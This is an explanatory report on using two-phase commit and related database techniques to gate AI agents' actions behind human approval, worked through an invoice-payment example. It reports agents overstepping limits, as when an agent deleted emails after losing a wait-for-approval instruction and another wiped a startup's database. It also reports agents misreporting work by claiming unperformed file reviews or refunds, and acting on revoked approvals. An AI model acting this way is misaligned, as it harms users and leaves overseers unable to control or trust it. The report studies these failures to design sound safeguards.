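# Two-phase commit as a model for human approval of AI agents' actions

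## What is two-phase commit, and why compare it with asking a person for permission?

Two-phase commit is a protocol that ensures a change is applied on every computer involved or on none of them. Each computer first prepares its part of the change and reports whether it can complete it. A coordinating computer then records a single decision, and all of them follow it. Engineers developed the protocol in the 1970s for jobs such as moving money between accounts on different machines. Software that requires a person's approval before an AI agent acts works in much the same way. The agent prepares a payment or a deletion, that piece of work stops, and the change happens only if the person says yes.

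### Agents and approval prompts

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop with tools. The model receives a task and generates text, some of which is tool calls. A tool call gives the name of a function, such as `send_payment`, and its arguments, such as a recipient and an amount. The model only generates text, so the runtime, the ordinary software around it, has to read the call and run the function. The runtime then returns the result to the model, which generates its next step. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a paper on checking what agents have actually changed, describes the typical agent as reading business records and then modifying databases, sending messages or calling outside services. A side effect is a change that an agent makes outside its own working memory, such as paying an invoice, sending a message or deleting a file. Reading an invoice has no side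 effect.

The runtime carries out the tool calls, so it is a convenient place to stop one. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation from Cloudflare, which hosts agents for developers, names payments, deletions and messages to outsiders as operations that need oversight. In one example, the developer sets a flag on only the function that opens an issue (a bug report or a task) on the code-hosting site GitHub. When code written by the model calls that function, the runtime stores the function's name and arguments and pauses before anything reaches GitHub. A person then reviews the call and approves or rejects it. If the person approves, the runtime restarts the same code from the top, fills in the results of earlier calls from a stored log, runs the approved call and continues. The pending call survives even if the agent's process goes to sleep in the meantime.

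Other designs store more. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposal for business software, has the runtime save a snapshot containing the tool's name, its parameters, the records they refer to and a risk assessment. The request then goes to the approver named in the tool's policy. If the approver agrees, the run resumes from the snapshot, so the amount or recipient cannot change between the request and the execution. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the refusal with the reasons and can pass them on to the user. Only the gated call has to wait, so the agent can work on other tasks.

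*A2H* (2026), a proposed standard for how agents contact people, describes an agent that traces a crash to a configuration problem and looks up Bob, the engineer who owns the service. The agent has found two files that might need the fix, so it asks Bob which one to patch and patches the one he picks. Next it needs to restart the production cluster, the group of machines that serves live users. It enters a suspended state and runs the restart command only after Bob approves.

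Approval is simple when an agent makes one call and one person gives one answer. It gets harder when an action has several parts that belong together, or when a machine crashes after the person answers but before the action runs. Database engineers faced both problems long before there were AI agents.

### One transfer, two databases

*Crash Recovery in a Distributed Data Storage System* (Lampson and Sturgis, 1979) starts with a small example. Account A holds $10, account B holds $15, and a program has to move $5 from A to B. It reads both balances, writes $5 to A and then writes $20 to B. If the machine crashes between the two writes and the second never happens, A holds $5, B still holds $15, and $5 has vanished. Swapping the order of the writes doesn't help, because the same crash would then leave $10 in A and $20 in B, which is $5 too much. If A and B are in different banks' databases,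 either bank's machine can crash, the program making the transfer can crash, or a message can get lost on the way.

The banks need atomic commitment, which means that either both databases record the transfer or neither does. The two changes form a transaction, a group of changes that must take effect as a whole or not at all.

Sending both banks an instruction to go ahead is not enough. *Distributed Recovery* (Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman, 1987) points out that one database may reject the instruction after the other has complied. One machine can also be down while the other works normally, and the working machine cannot tell whether the other has crashed or is just out of reach. It can only wait for a reply for a fixed period, called the timeout, and then treat silence as a failure.

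### The protocol, message by message

Two-phase commit gets a promise from each database before either acts. A coordinator collects votes from the two databases, called the participants, and records the decision. The coordinator and participants each keep a log on storage that survives a crash, and much of the protocol specifies which log entries must exist before which messages are sent.

The coordinator first sends both banks a *prepare* message to find out whether they can complete the transfer. Either before or after sending it, the coordinator records in its log that the transaction has begun and which banks are taking part.

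Bank A now checks that it can do its part, for instance that the account exists and holds at least $5. If so, it saves the new balance to durable storage without applying it yet, writes a yes entry in its log, and only then sends its *vote*. If Bank A sent a yes vote first and crashed before writing the entry, it would restart with no record of its vote and drop the transfer, while the coordinator might already have told Bank B to add the $5. Bank A can log a no vote before or after sending it, because a bank that restarts with no entry drops the transfer anyway.

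If both banks vote yes, the coordinator writes a commit entry in its log and then sends the *decision* to both banks. The decision is made when the entry reaches durable storage. This moment is the commit point, after which nobody may call the transfer off. Here too, the coordinator must write the entry before it sends the message. If a coordinator restarts and finds no recorded decision for a transaction, it aborts, meaning that it records a decision not to carry the transaction out. If it had already sent a commit message, Bank A could have paid out on a transfer that the coordinator then cancelled. If either bank votes no, or a vote doesn't arrive before the timeout, the coordinator records an abort and tells every bank that voted yes.

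Each bank writes the decision in its own log, applies or discards the new balance, and sends an *acknowledgement*. In the version taught in Ramakrishnan and Gehrke's *Database Management Systems*, the coordinator closes the transaction with an end entry after receiving the last acknowledgement. Until then, it has to keep its record of the decision, because a bank that missed the decision because it was down may need it after recovering.

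Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, count 3*N* − 1 messages for a two-phase commit with *N* participants when nothing goes wrong, excluding acknowledgements. The count assumes that one participant starts the process by preparing without being asked, so two banks exchange five messages with the coordinator. The machines must also wait at several points for a disk to finish writing.

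### What any such protocol must guarantee

Two-phase commit is one member of a family, and Bernstein and colleagues set out what every member owes its users. In slightly simplified form:

- All participants that reach a decision reach the same one.
- A participant cannot reverse a decision it has reached.
- The decision can be commit only if every vote was yes.
- If every vote was yes and nothing failed, the decision is commit.

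They also require that every participant eventually reaches a decision once people have repaired all the failures and no new ones occur for long enough.

The protocol must be required to commit when all goes well. Otherwise, one that always aborted would meet the requirements because it would never lose $5, even though it would never move the money.

The transfer can commit only if both banks vote yes, but it can still fail after they do, for example if Bank B's vote reaches the coordinator after the timeout. Requiring unanimity also gives each bank a veto. Until Bank A votes yes, it can drop the transfer for any reason, without consulting anyone, but it gives up that freedom once it does.

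Gray and Lamport describe the same thing as a set of states. A participant starts in the *working* state, where it can abort on its own. It can then move to *prepared*, and from there to *committed* once every participant has reached *prepared*. A participant that has *committed* or *aborted* stays in that state permanently.

### How a yes vote can leave a bank stuck

A machine that restarts after a crash has lost whatever was in its working memory and has only its log to go on. Bernstein and colleagues go through what it may find there:

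| Machine | What its log holds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | A decision | Stands by the decision |
| Coordinator | A started transaction, no decision | Records an abort |
| Participant | A decision | Stands by the decision |
| Participant | No yes vote and no decision | Records an abort |
| Participant | A yes vote, no decision | Has to ask the other machines |

A bank that has voted yes but not received the decision is the only machine here that cannot decide the outcome alone. This can happen even if the bank itself never crashes. Suppose both banks have voted yes and the coordinator fails before sending its decision to either of them. Bank A waits until its timeout expires. It cannot take the $5 out of the account, because it has no information ruling out a no vote from Bank B. It cannot drop the transfer either, because it also cannot rule out that the coordinator recorded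 a commit and Bank B has already added the money.

So Bank A asks Bank B, but Bank B has also voted yes and heard nothing. The two banks still can't tell whether to commit or abort, because the coordinator may have written either decision in its log before it went down. Bank B could have resolved this if it had received the decision, which it could have passed on, or if it had not yet voted, because it could then have aborted the transaction for both banks.

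This condition is called blocking. The participant has voted yes but has not heard the decision, so it may neither proceed nor withdraw. Until the repair is finished, Bank A has to keep the account locked so that no other transaction can spend the money. The coordinator never gets into this state because it makes the decision itself. Asking the other participants makes blocking rarer, but no protocol can rule it out if communication can fail.

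The reasoning so far also depends on the assumption that a machine either works correctly or stops. Bernstein and colleagues make this assumption and admit that it is an idealisation. Lampson and Sturgis assume that their system will detect any processor malfunction and turn it into a crash before it does damage, and they grant that a reader may well doubt this. The assumption is often close enough to true for a bank's database, but an AI agent can keep running and wrongly report that everything is ready.

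### From contracts to databases and back

Jim Gray described the protocol in his 1978 course notes on database operating systems. Butler Lampson and Howard Sturgis were circulating a paper on crash recovery by 1976 but never formally published it. Their 1979 version has perhaps the plainest statement of the idea. In the first phase, the system records what it intends to write without changing the stored data, and the last step of this phase commits the transaction. In the second phase, it writes the data. If a crash interrupts the second phase, the system restarts that phase, repeating it until it finishes.

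*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) derives the idea of a transaction from contract law, where parties negotiate and then bind themselves with a signature, a handshake or a nod. Parties who distrust each other appoint an intermediary, such as an escrow officer, to coordinate the commitment. Gray's other example is a Christian wedding, in which the minister asks the bride and groom in turn whether they agree and pronounces them married only if both say "I do". Once a deal is binding, a party who regrets it generally has to make another transaction to put things right. Because engineers took the pattern from human consent, it is less odd to apply it to a person reviewing an agent's request to pay an invoice.

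An approval prompt and two-phase commit both separate being ready to act from acting, and both put a recorded decision in between. In Cloudflare's example, the stored function call is ready to run but has changed nothing on GitHub, much as Bank A has stored its new balance but not yet put it into effect. The call is a staged action, which is fully prepared but can still be withdrawn. The tool runs only after a person answers the prompt. It is less obvious than it looks whether that person is more like a bank casting a vote or like the coordinator.

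Some recent designs for agents borrow database vocabulary. *Cordon* (2026) groups an agent's tool use into transactions. A commit releases the staged side effects that have approval, and an abort keeps staged side effects from ever becoming visible outside. *Guarded Commits* (2026) requires approval directly before each irreversible action, such as merging an agent's changes into a shared codebase. The component that performs the merge must first check the stored approval against the exact pending action. An ordinary activity log cannot serve as this approval, because it records past actions and does not authorize the next one. The paper explicitly limits "transaction" to a discipline for irreversible side effects, and does not extend a database's guarantees to everything the agent does along the way.

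## Which part does the person play in the protocol?

Suppose an agent at a small company has to settle a supplier's invoice for 4,200 euros. It has to mark the invoice as paid in the ledger, send a bank transfer, and email the supplier that the money is on its way. The company can correct the ledger afterwards, but it can't count on getting the transfer back, and it can't unsend the email. An 84-euro late fee applies from 17:00. The agent acts on behalf of the finance manager, so she is the principal, and nothing may go out without her approval.

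### Coordinator or voter

The manager could be the coordinator. The agent would prepare the three side effects, report that they were ready, and wait for her decision, much as the two banks waited for their coordinator's. Alternatively, she could be one of the voters, with the agent's runtime as the coordinator. The runtime would collect votes from her and from the software that prepares each side effect, and record a commit only if every vote was yes.

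If everyone answers promptly, the two arrangements give the same result. They differ when the manager doesn't answer.

If the manager is the coordinator, her silence blocks the participants just as a coordinator crash would. The payment stays staged while she is in a meeting. A colleague can't safely pay the invoice by hand, because the manager might still approve the payment and the company would then pay twice. Common agent software waits like this by default. According to documentation from LangChain, the company behind the agent framework LangGraph, an interrupt saves the agent's state and then "waits indefinitely" for someone to resume it. Cloudflare offers a similar approval step, which can wait for months.

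If she is a voter, her silence is a missing vote, and the coordinator can abort after a timeout. A yes that arrives at 18:30 finds a closed transaction and has no effect. Aborting doesn't save the 84 euros. But it frees the money set aside for the payment, and it lets the agent report in time that the invoice is still unpaid, so that a colleague can step in. (How long to wait is a separate problem.)

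If the manager remained the coordinator but an hour of silence counted as a no, software would decide whenever she didn't, so she would effectively be a voter.

The runtime also suits the role of coordinator because the protocol requires the coordinator to keep records, which software does better than people. This arrangement also extends easily to a company that wants two signatures on large payments, since the coordinator only has to collect one more vote.

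If the person is a voter, her approval also can't override a failed automatic check. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) proposes a design in which software called a guard checks every action. A human reviewer can authorize a new action or a change to the rules, but this approval doesn't turn a failed check into a passed one, and the approved action has to pass the guard again. If the payment software finds that the supplier's account number doesn't match the one on file, the transfer shouldn't go through even if the manager approves it. She can correct the file if it is out of date, and the agent can then propose the payment again.

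The principal keeps a full veto even though she has the same standing as a piece of payment software, and the company decides which rules the coordinator applies. She loses only the ability to override a failed check with one click or leave a payment undecided forever.

### Why the language model should not coordinate

A developer could skip the coordinator, instruct the model to request permission before paying, and let it judge whether permission was given. Many people use agents this way.

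Chang and Geng (2026) argue in *Mnemosyne* that a model can't be the judge of its own proposals. Their example is a family's Thanksgiving plan. The father's flight is late, so a model reworks the afternoon's car journeys. The new schedule looks fine, but it uses the off-peak driving time for a trip that now falls in rush hour, and it silently drops the trip to collect Grandma. In their system the model can only propose. A deterministic gate checks each proposal against declared constraints and the plan's current state, and it rejects this schedule.

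Chang and Geng prove a theorem about this separation. It assumes that the model can only emit proposals, that admission through the gate is the only way to add to the log of committed changes, and that the gate admits only proposals that satisfy the constraints. Under these assumptions, every committed change satisfies the constraints, however incompetent or dishonest the model is. They call the theorem deliberately simple, and the guarantee depends mostly on its assumptions. The gate won't catch a hazard that the constraints leave out, and they have tested, but not proved, that their code has no way around the gate. In a small trial, four models submitted 40 proposals while tasks were running, and the gate rejected 16 of them. A model acting as its own coordinator would presumably have committed at least some of those.

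A coordinator also has to keep track of what it is waiting for. A model works from a limited amount of text, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the runtime replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email without approval before compaction. After compaction, it did so in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the instruction was missing from the summary.

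They were following up a real case in which Summer Yue had given the agent OpenClaw a similar instruction. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent began deleting emails. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced Yue's account on his blog, with a screenshot that shows the agent continuing despite several orders to stop.

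Better summaries would help. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) finds that in real coding sessions, compaction drops instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Wang and colleagues built a tool that stores such instructions separately and keeps more than 90% of them. But when they restated the approval rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions. They tested only one open-weight model, and a stronger one might do better, but a rate anywhere near that would be unacceptable for bank transfers. A runtime that refuses to send a transfer without a stored approval doesn't depend on the model's memory.

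The refusal works only if the agent can't reach the bank by another route. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of a startup called PocketOS, along with its backups. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the hosting company's interface let a single call do this without confirmation, and access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach beyond the test environment. *Guarded Commits* therefore gives the credential to a separate component, which this report calls the executor, and lets only a transaction manager change a transaction's state. An attacker who takes over the agent can block actions but can't forge an approval. This protection is lost if the agent runs commands in a terminal with access to the user's own credentials, as some coding tools allow.

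### The states of a transaction

With the runtime as coordinator, a transaction is always in one of seven states:

- **Open:** the agent is still putting the transaction together.
- **Staged:** every side effect is ready and can still be withdrawn. The person has not answered.
- **Approved:** the person has said yes, but the coordinator has not yet decided to proceed.
- **Releasing:** the commit point has passed, and the executor is carrying out the side effects.
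- **Done:** nothing is left to carry out.
- **Aborted:** the coordinator has recorded that the transaction will not go ahead.
- **Outcome unknown:** the executor has attempted a side effect and can't tell whether it happened.

The coordinator records every change of state in the log, but others can cause a change. As in the database protocol, the log entry must reach durable storage before anyone acts on it.

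| Change of state | Who may trigger it | What must be written first |
|---|---|---|
| New → open | The agent, by proposing a transaction | An identifier and the list of required voters |
| Open → staged | The coordinator, once all the software participants have voted yes | The exact content of each side effect, and the votes |
| Staged → approved | The principal | The approval record |
| Approved → releasing | The coordinator, after confirming that the approval still holds | The commit entry, with an idempotency key for each side effect |
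| Releasing → done | The coordinator, on evidence from the outside services | A confirmation for each side effect |
| Releasing → outcome unknown | The executor, when an attempt ends without a clear answer | Which side effect is in doubt, and when the executor tried it |
| Outcome unknown → releasing or done | The coordinator or a person, after finding out what happened | The evidence |
| Open, staged or approved → aborted | The agent, the principal, any participant or the coordinator | The abort entry |

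Only the coordinator can commit a transaction, but almost anyone can abort it before the commit point, because an unnecessary abort causes a delay and perhaps a late fee but never sends money to the wrong place.

The database protocol doesn't need a separate *approved* state because its coordinator can commit as soon as the last yes vote arrives. A person may approve an action hours before it is due to run and change her mind before then, so it makes sense to store her vote and the coordinator's decision as separate entries.

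*Outcome unknown* is also an addition. A database can safely apply the same stored balance twice, but a bank that receives the same transfer request twice might execute both. *Cordon* handles this by tracking each outgoing message or payment separately. Before committing, it writes a manifest listing the staged changes and the pending external effects. After a crash, it won't resend anything it may already have sent unless it has evidence that the earlier attempt failed.

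A transaction cannot move from *releasing* back to *aborted*. If the bank flatly refuses the transfer after the commit point, the transaction stays in *releasing* until someone fixes the problem or records a compensation, such as a ledger correction. In both cases, the decision to pay stays in the log.

### The invoice, from start to finish

At 14:05 the agent reads the invoice and proposes the payment. The coordinator opens a transaction in which the agent has no vote, and lists the four required voters: the ledger software, the payment software, the mail software and the finance manager.

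By 14:07 the three programs have prepared their parts. The ledger software has checked that the invoice is unpaid and the amount is correct. The payment software has looked up the company's balance and compared the supplier's account number with the one on file, and the mail software has stored the finished email. Each saves what it has prepared and votes yes. The coordinator records the transaction as staged and only then requests the manager's approval. Gray and Lamport let participants prepare in any order, but a person should come last, so that she can see exactly what will go out and doesn't waste time on a payment that a routine check would have stopped.

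The manager reads the request at 15:20 and says yes. The coordinator stores the approval record, and the transaction is now approved, though the manager could still cancel it.

A minute later the coordinator confirms that the approval is still in force and writes the commit entry, which marks the commit point. The executor, which alone holds the bank credential, marks the ledger first because that step is the easiest to correct. It then sends the transfer with its idempotency key and waits for the bank to confirm. It sends the email last because the email says that the money is on its way. At 15:22 the coordinator has all three confirmations and marks the transaction done, more than an hour and a half before the late fee would apply.

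### How practitioners have used the pattern

Developers have been building simpler versions of this since late 2025. *How to Design Transactional Agentic AI Systems with LangGraph Using Two-Phase Commit* (Razzaq, 2025), a tutorial on the AI news site MarkTechPost, describes an agent that stages reversible changes, checks them against fixed rules, pauses for a person's approval, and then either commits the changes or rolls them back. This would suit the ledger entry. A rollback can't undo a payment or an email that has already been sent, so both would have to wait until after the approval.

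*Human-in-the-Loop*, a lesson from a programming course, teaches a pattern called propose-then-commit and describes it as the consensus of 2026. The agent stores a proposed action along with its purpose, the data behind it, the worst that could happen and a plan for undoing it. A person reviews the proposal, and the action runs if the person agrees. The software then reads the affected system to check that the change happened. In one exercise, the idempotency key depends only on the conversation and the action, so a retry produces the same key and has no second effect. When the student adds a timestamp, every retry gets a new key and the payment goes out twice.

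The final check is the lesson's best idea, and the *done* state above depends on the same kind of evidence. But the lesson has no separate decision between the person's yes and the execution, so there is no obvious place to notice that the approval has lapsed.

Park's *GO-GATE* describes an open-source tool that uses the most database vocabulary, including a promise of "database-style" two-phase commit guarantees. The tool sorts operations by risk. Low-risk operations run automatically, medium-risk ones get an extra check, and high-risk or unrecognized ones wait for a person. In Park's example, the agent can write a local file at once but needs approval to push code to a shared repository. In the terms used here, the person is a required voter for some transactions and has no vote in others, which is a sensible way to save their attention. However, each call in the example carries a single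 operation, so a transfer and its ledger entry would not be linked. The example includes the pause of two-phase commit but not the all-or-nothing guarantee across several systems. The project is also very small. Park announced it in February 2026 under the username billyxp74, and a listing from that time shows two stars on GitHub.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Two-phase commit assumes that a voter may crash but won't misreport. *Open commit protocols tolerating commission failures* (Rothermel and Pappe, 1993) describes this as assuming that the machines are "sane". The stronger protocol in Zhao's *A Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Commit Protocol* replaces the single coordinator with 3*f* + 1 copies, of which up to *f* may behave arbitrarily. A participant acts on a decision only after *f* + 1 copies have sent it the same one, so at least one of those copies must be working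 correctly. But Zhao concedes that no commit protocol can deal with a participant that votes to commit while aborting.

Agents do something close to this. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review sets of files that fitted comfortably in their context windows. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent read none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap in its report. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

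Reviewing files isn't the same as paying invoices, but Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found the same behavior in simulated customer service. Agents announced refunds and bookings that the database didn't contain. These false claims made up 45–48% of failures on airline and retail tasks. Because most runs succeeded, they occurred in about 6% of runs across all the tasks, still a lot for a system that handles money. On telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, false claims made up only 3% of failures. Advani doesn't claim that the checking caused the difference, because only one setting allowed it.

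In the invoice example, a manager could approve a payment because the agent says it compared the invoice with the order, when it never opened the order. So the agent has no vote in the run above. The votes come from software that reads the ledger and the bank balance directly, and *done* requires a confirmation from the bank.

The protocol also depends on voters checking what they vote on. A bank's software checks the balance every time, but a person may click yes without reading, and the log entry then looks the same as one from a careful review. In that case, the approval step delays the action without adding any protection beyond the automatic checks.

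Finally, a person's yes is a permission she may withdraw, not a promise like a database's. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes a case in which an agent prepares a software deployment and someone then revokes its only approval. The deployment itself hasn't changed, so an agent relying on what it saw earlier will go ahead. The five models in the paper's tests mostly went on to produce unauthorized effects when nothing alerted them to such changes. The paper proposes requiring a valid approval for the exact action at the moment it commits.

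The protocol can let the manager withdraw her approval. If her withdrawal reaches the coordinator before the commit entry, the coordinator aborts. After that she is too late, and the coordinator can tell her so. Yue found that sending the withdrawal to the agent is much less reliable. However, a last-minute withdrawal wastes everything the other participants have prepared.

The bank's promise is harder to replace. The payment software can confirm at 14:07 that the account holds enough money, but unless the bank has reserved that money, another payment may have used it up by 15:21.

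## How can an action be prepared without taking effect?

A database controls everything it prepares. In the $5 transfer, Bank A could save the new balance beside the old one, lock the account, and switch to the new balance whenever the decision to commit arrived. An agent's actions often affect things its software has much less control over, such as a supplier's inbox, a hotel's booking system or a folder that colleagues are also using. A yes vote can then mean anything from "this will work whenever it is approved" to "this would probably work if it ran now".

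### What the software can undo alone

Gray sorted the actions in a transaction into three classes. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, never need undoing. The system can undo protected actions, such as database updates, and must do so if the transaction aborts. Real actions, such as moving an airplane's wings or dispensing cash, are permanent once they happen. The system therefore only logs a real action before the commit and performs it afterwards.

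*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a paper on software for running agents, proposes a stricter test that classifies side effects as reversible or irreversible. A side effect is reversible if the runtime can restore the affected object from a recent snapshot without outside help. A file change held in memory is reversible. Sending an email, posting in a public channel, or deleting a file from a remote store that the runtime doesn't control is irreversible. Whether a side effect is reversible therefore depends on who controls the object as well as on the operation. Deleting a file may be harmless in a copied folder but permanent in a customer's cloud storage.

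A refundable hotel booking fails this test too, because only the hotel can cancel it. The booking would still count as reversible in many designs, so two developers could reasonably put the same tool in different classes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running over long periods, notes that outside effects often can't be literally undone because the agent doesn't own them. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back.

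### Shadow copies

For files and other local data, the simplest preparation is to let the agent work on a copy. *Cordon* calls this copy shadow state. It stores the agent's edits in a separate directory, with a list that maps each file in the real workspace to its staged version or to a marker for deletion. If the agent reads a file it has just edited, it gets the edited version, while everyone else still sees the old one. If the agent runs a command, Cordon copies the real workspace, applies the staged changes to the copy, and runs the command there, by default without network access. A commit moves the approved changes into the real workspace, and an abort discards the staged changes.

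Preparing an action gives a strong guarantee here because the new contents already exist, and applying them takes one more step on a machine that the company controls. The guarantee can still fail if a colleague edits the real file in the meantime, because the staged version was based on the old one. It can also fail if the agent uses a tool that changes things outside the copy. Cordon blocks such tools, or at least records that they have crossed the boundary.

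The copy also makes an abort cleaner. In 15 trials with deliberately failed tasks, Cordon discarded the staged changes in a median of about 4 milliseconds, and the agent's task could resume every time. The restore and reset commands of Git, the standard version-control program, left behind a median of 73 differences, mostly because they ignore files that Git isn't tracking, and none of the tasks could resume. Adding Git's clean command fixed 12 of the 15 trials, but Git still didn't restore changed file permissions.

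### Outboxes

An outgoing message has no copy to work on, so the software stores the message in what developers call an outbox and sends it only after the commit. Each entry in Cordon's outbox records the destination, the content, an idempotency key, and whether the message has been sent.

Placing a message in the outbox is a promise that its content is fixed and that the software will try to send it. Delivery isn't guaranteed, because the mail server may be down or the address may no longer exist. The sending software can also fail. Richardson warns in *Pattern: Transactional outbox* that the program that empties an outbox may crash after sending a message but before recording the send. When it restarts, it sends the message again, so the recipient's system has to tolerate repeats.

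An outbox also limits the agent, which is told only that the call is in the queue and gets no answer from the outside service. That is fine for an email at the end of a task, but not for a flight booking if the agent needs the confirmed dates to choose a hotel.

### Holds that expire

Some outside services offer their own prepare phase. When a customer pays by card, the customer's bank can approve the charge before any money moves. Stripe's *Payment capture strategies* explains that the bank sets the money aside so the customer can't spend it elsewhere, and the merchant collects it later, a step called capture. With most cards, the merchant has about seven days to capture the money.

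A card hold is the closest thing outside a database to a participant's yes vote. It protects the money from other purchases, whereas the payment software in the invoice example checked the company's balance but reserved nothing. Unlike a yes vote, a card hold expires. A database participant that has voted yes must wait for the decision however long it takes, which is how blocking arises. A card hold never blocks for long, because the bank releases the money if the merchant misses the deadline. The expiry also limits how long the software can wait for a person to approve the purchase, since by day eight the money is no longer reserved.

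An agent can't control how long a hold lasts. For in-person payments, Stripe lists two days for Mastercard and five for Visa (more exactly, 4 days and 18 hours). In April 2024, Visa lengthened its window for in-person payments and shortened it for some online payments. Because the rules can change without notice, Stripe's *Extended authorizations* advises developers to read the expiry time from the charge details Stripe returns. According to Airwallex's *Place a hold on a payment method*, a merchant can capture less than the original amount but not more, and the bank or card network may reject a very late capture.

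A transaction that needs several holds can rely on all of them only until the first one expires. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software developers, suggests getting all the holds before starting the work and finishing before any of them runs out. Waiting for a person's answer after getting the holds makes it harder to finish in time.

### Dry runs

A dry run predicts what an action would do. ToolEmu, a 2024 system for testing agents before release, has them call imitation tools in a sandbox. *POLAR* (2026) works closer to the moment of approval. It checks a proposed series of tool calls against its information about the current state and works out which further calls would restore that state. Before approving the calls, a reviewer can see how to undo them. *POLAR* doesn't simulate everything the calls would change.

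A dry run predicts what an action would do, but doesn't guarantee that the action can be carried out later. The prediction may be wrong, and even a correct one can be out of date a second later because a dry run reserves nothing. A dry run gives a person useful evidence for a decision, but a participant shouldn't vote yes based on a prediction alone if it could get a hold instead.

### Acting first and compensating later

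If the agent needs a real answer and the service offers no hold, the software can carry out the action before the transaction commits and cancel it if the transaction aborts. For a flight, "prepared" then means that the seat is booked and the airline's terms allow cancellation. The airline can break the promise that the booking can be undone by refusing to cancel it or by keeping part of the money.

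Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, turned this into a general method for handling long transactions, which hold database resources and make shorter transactions wait. A saga splits a long transaction into a series of short ones, each of which takes effect as soon as it finishes. The database system guarantees that either the whole series completes or compensating transactions run to amend the part that finished.

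Sagas suit long tasks whose steps rarely fail and are easy to cancel. Other work doesn't have to wait for the whole task to end, and the agent gets real confirmations instead of notices that its actions are queued. A failed step also doesn't always require undoing the earlier ones. In Microsoft's example, a customer has booked three flights but can't get a room at the chosen hotel. Offering another hotel is better than cancelling the flights, and Microsoft recommends leaving that choice to the customer.

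But compensation may not fully undo an action. A cancelled flight may bring only a partial refund, and the cancellation itself can fail. Microsoft therefore advises developers to record the compensation's progress, make each step safe to repeat, and alert a person if it gets stuck. Gray proposed something similar in 1981. Each finished step would log the name and details of its compensating transaction, which could, as a last resort, send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

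Other people can also see a saga's intermediate results. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* warns of dirty reads, in which one process reads data that another has changed but is still working on. If an agent marks an invoice as paid and reverses the entry an hour later, a colleague may already have told the supplier that the payment was sent.

Several agent systems follow the same approach. *POLAR* describes SagaLLM, an earlier system by Chang and Geng, which generates a compensating action for each step while it builds the workflow and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS uses a separate agent to undo actions, which keeps a stack of those taken so far. Both systems require that each action can be at least roughly undone.

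An agent can't undo an email. It can send a correction, but the supplier may already have shipped goods because of the first message. Sagas also weaken the principal's veto. If the agent books a hotel room before asking her, she can only cancel the booking, and she may owe a fee for something she never approved. A company that wants to use sagas should therefore decide in advance which actions an agent may take before getting approval.

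### The three invoice actions

In the invoice example, the ledger entry is the easiest to prepare because the company controls the ledger. The ledger software can store the new entry without showing it, much as a shadow copy does. This is better than marking the invoice as paid at once and correcting the entry later, which would leave the ledger wrong between 14:07 and 15:21. Later correction is still a respectable method in bookkeeping, where, as Gray notes, accountants never alter the books but add a compensating entry.

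The bank transfer is a real action in Gray's sense. The payment software stores the complete instruction and sends nothing. If the bank offers to reserve the 4,200 euros, the software should accept.

The email is also a real action and belongs in the outbox. Sending it requires no reservation, and little can go wrong beyond a failed or repeated delivery.

These classes also explain the order in which the executor carried out the actions. Microsoft's guide to sagas divides a workflow into steps that the software can compensate for, a pivot that marks the point of no return, and later steps that it can safely repeat until they succeed. The ledger entry comes before the pivot, the transfer is the pivot, and the email follows. A saga reaches the point of no return when the transfer succeeds, so if the bank refused the transfer, the software would reverse the ledger entry and stop. Two-phase commit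 reaches that point earlier, when the coordinator records the decision to send the money.

### How Atomix combines the methods

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a runtime that carries out some actions early and holds others back. Its example is an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then emails a confirmation. If the flight reservation fails, the software can cancel the hotel for a fee, but it has to stop the email before sending.

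Each tool sits behind an adapter, a short piece of code written by a developer. When the agent calls the tool, the adapter records which resources the call reads and which it may change. A resource might be a file, an order or a customer's booking. The adapter also supplies an idempotency key and the class of the side effect, which determines what Atomix does with it:

| Class | Example | When the agent calls the tool | On commit | On abort |
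|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable | Local file change | Stores the change | Applies it | Discards it |
| Reversible | Hotel reservation | Makes the reservation | Accepts it as final | Cancels it |
| Irreversible | Email or transfer | Holds the call back | Makes the call | Discards the call |

When no calls are pending, the software that manages the workflow seals the transaction so that nothing more can be added. If a later call would add a side effect, Atomix rejects it and aborts the whole transaction. Sealing is at least as important when a person has to approve, because no one can sensibly agree to a set of actions that may still grow. In the invoice example, the coordinator would have to seal the transaction before asking the manager.

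A sealed transaction may still have to wait for earlier work. Suppose that one agent is updating a supplier's account number while another prepares a payment to the same supplier. Atomix numbers the transactions, so the update might be number 7 and the payment number 8. It also keeps a counter for each resource, called the frontier. The workflow software may raise a resource's frontier to 8 only when every transaction numbered below 8 that touches the resource has finished. In general, a transaction with number *e* may commit only if

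frontier(*r*) ≥ *e* for every resource *r* that it has read or may change.

The payment therefore waits for the update, even if the payment was ready first. It would still go to the old account, so Atomix also gives each resource a version number that rises with every committed change. When the payment's turn comes, Atomix detects that the account number has changed since the agent read it, aborts the payment, and schedules another attempt with the new account number.

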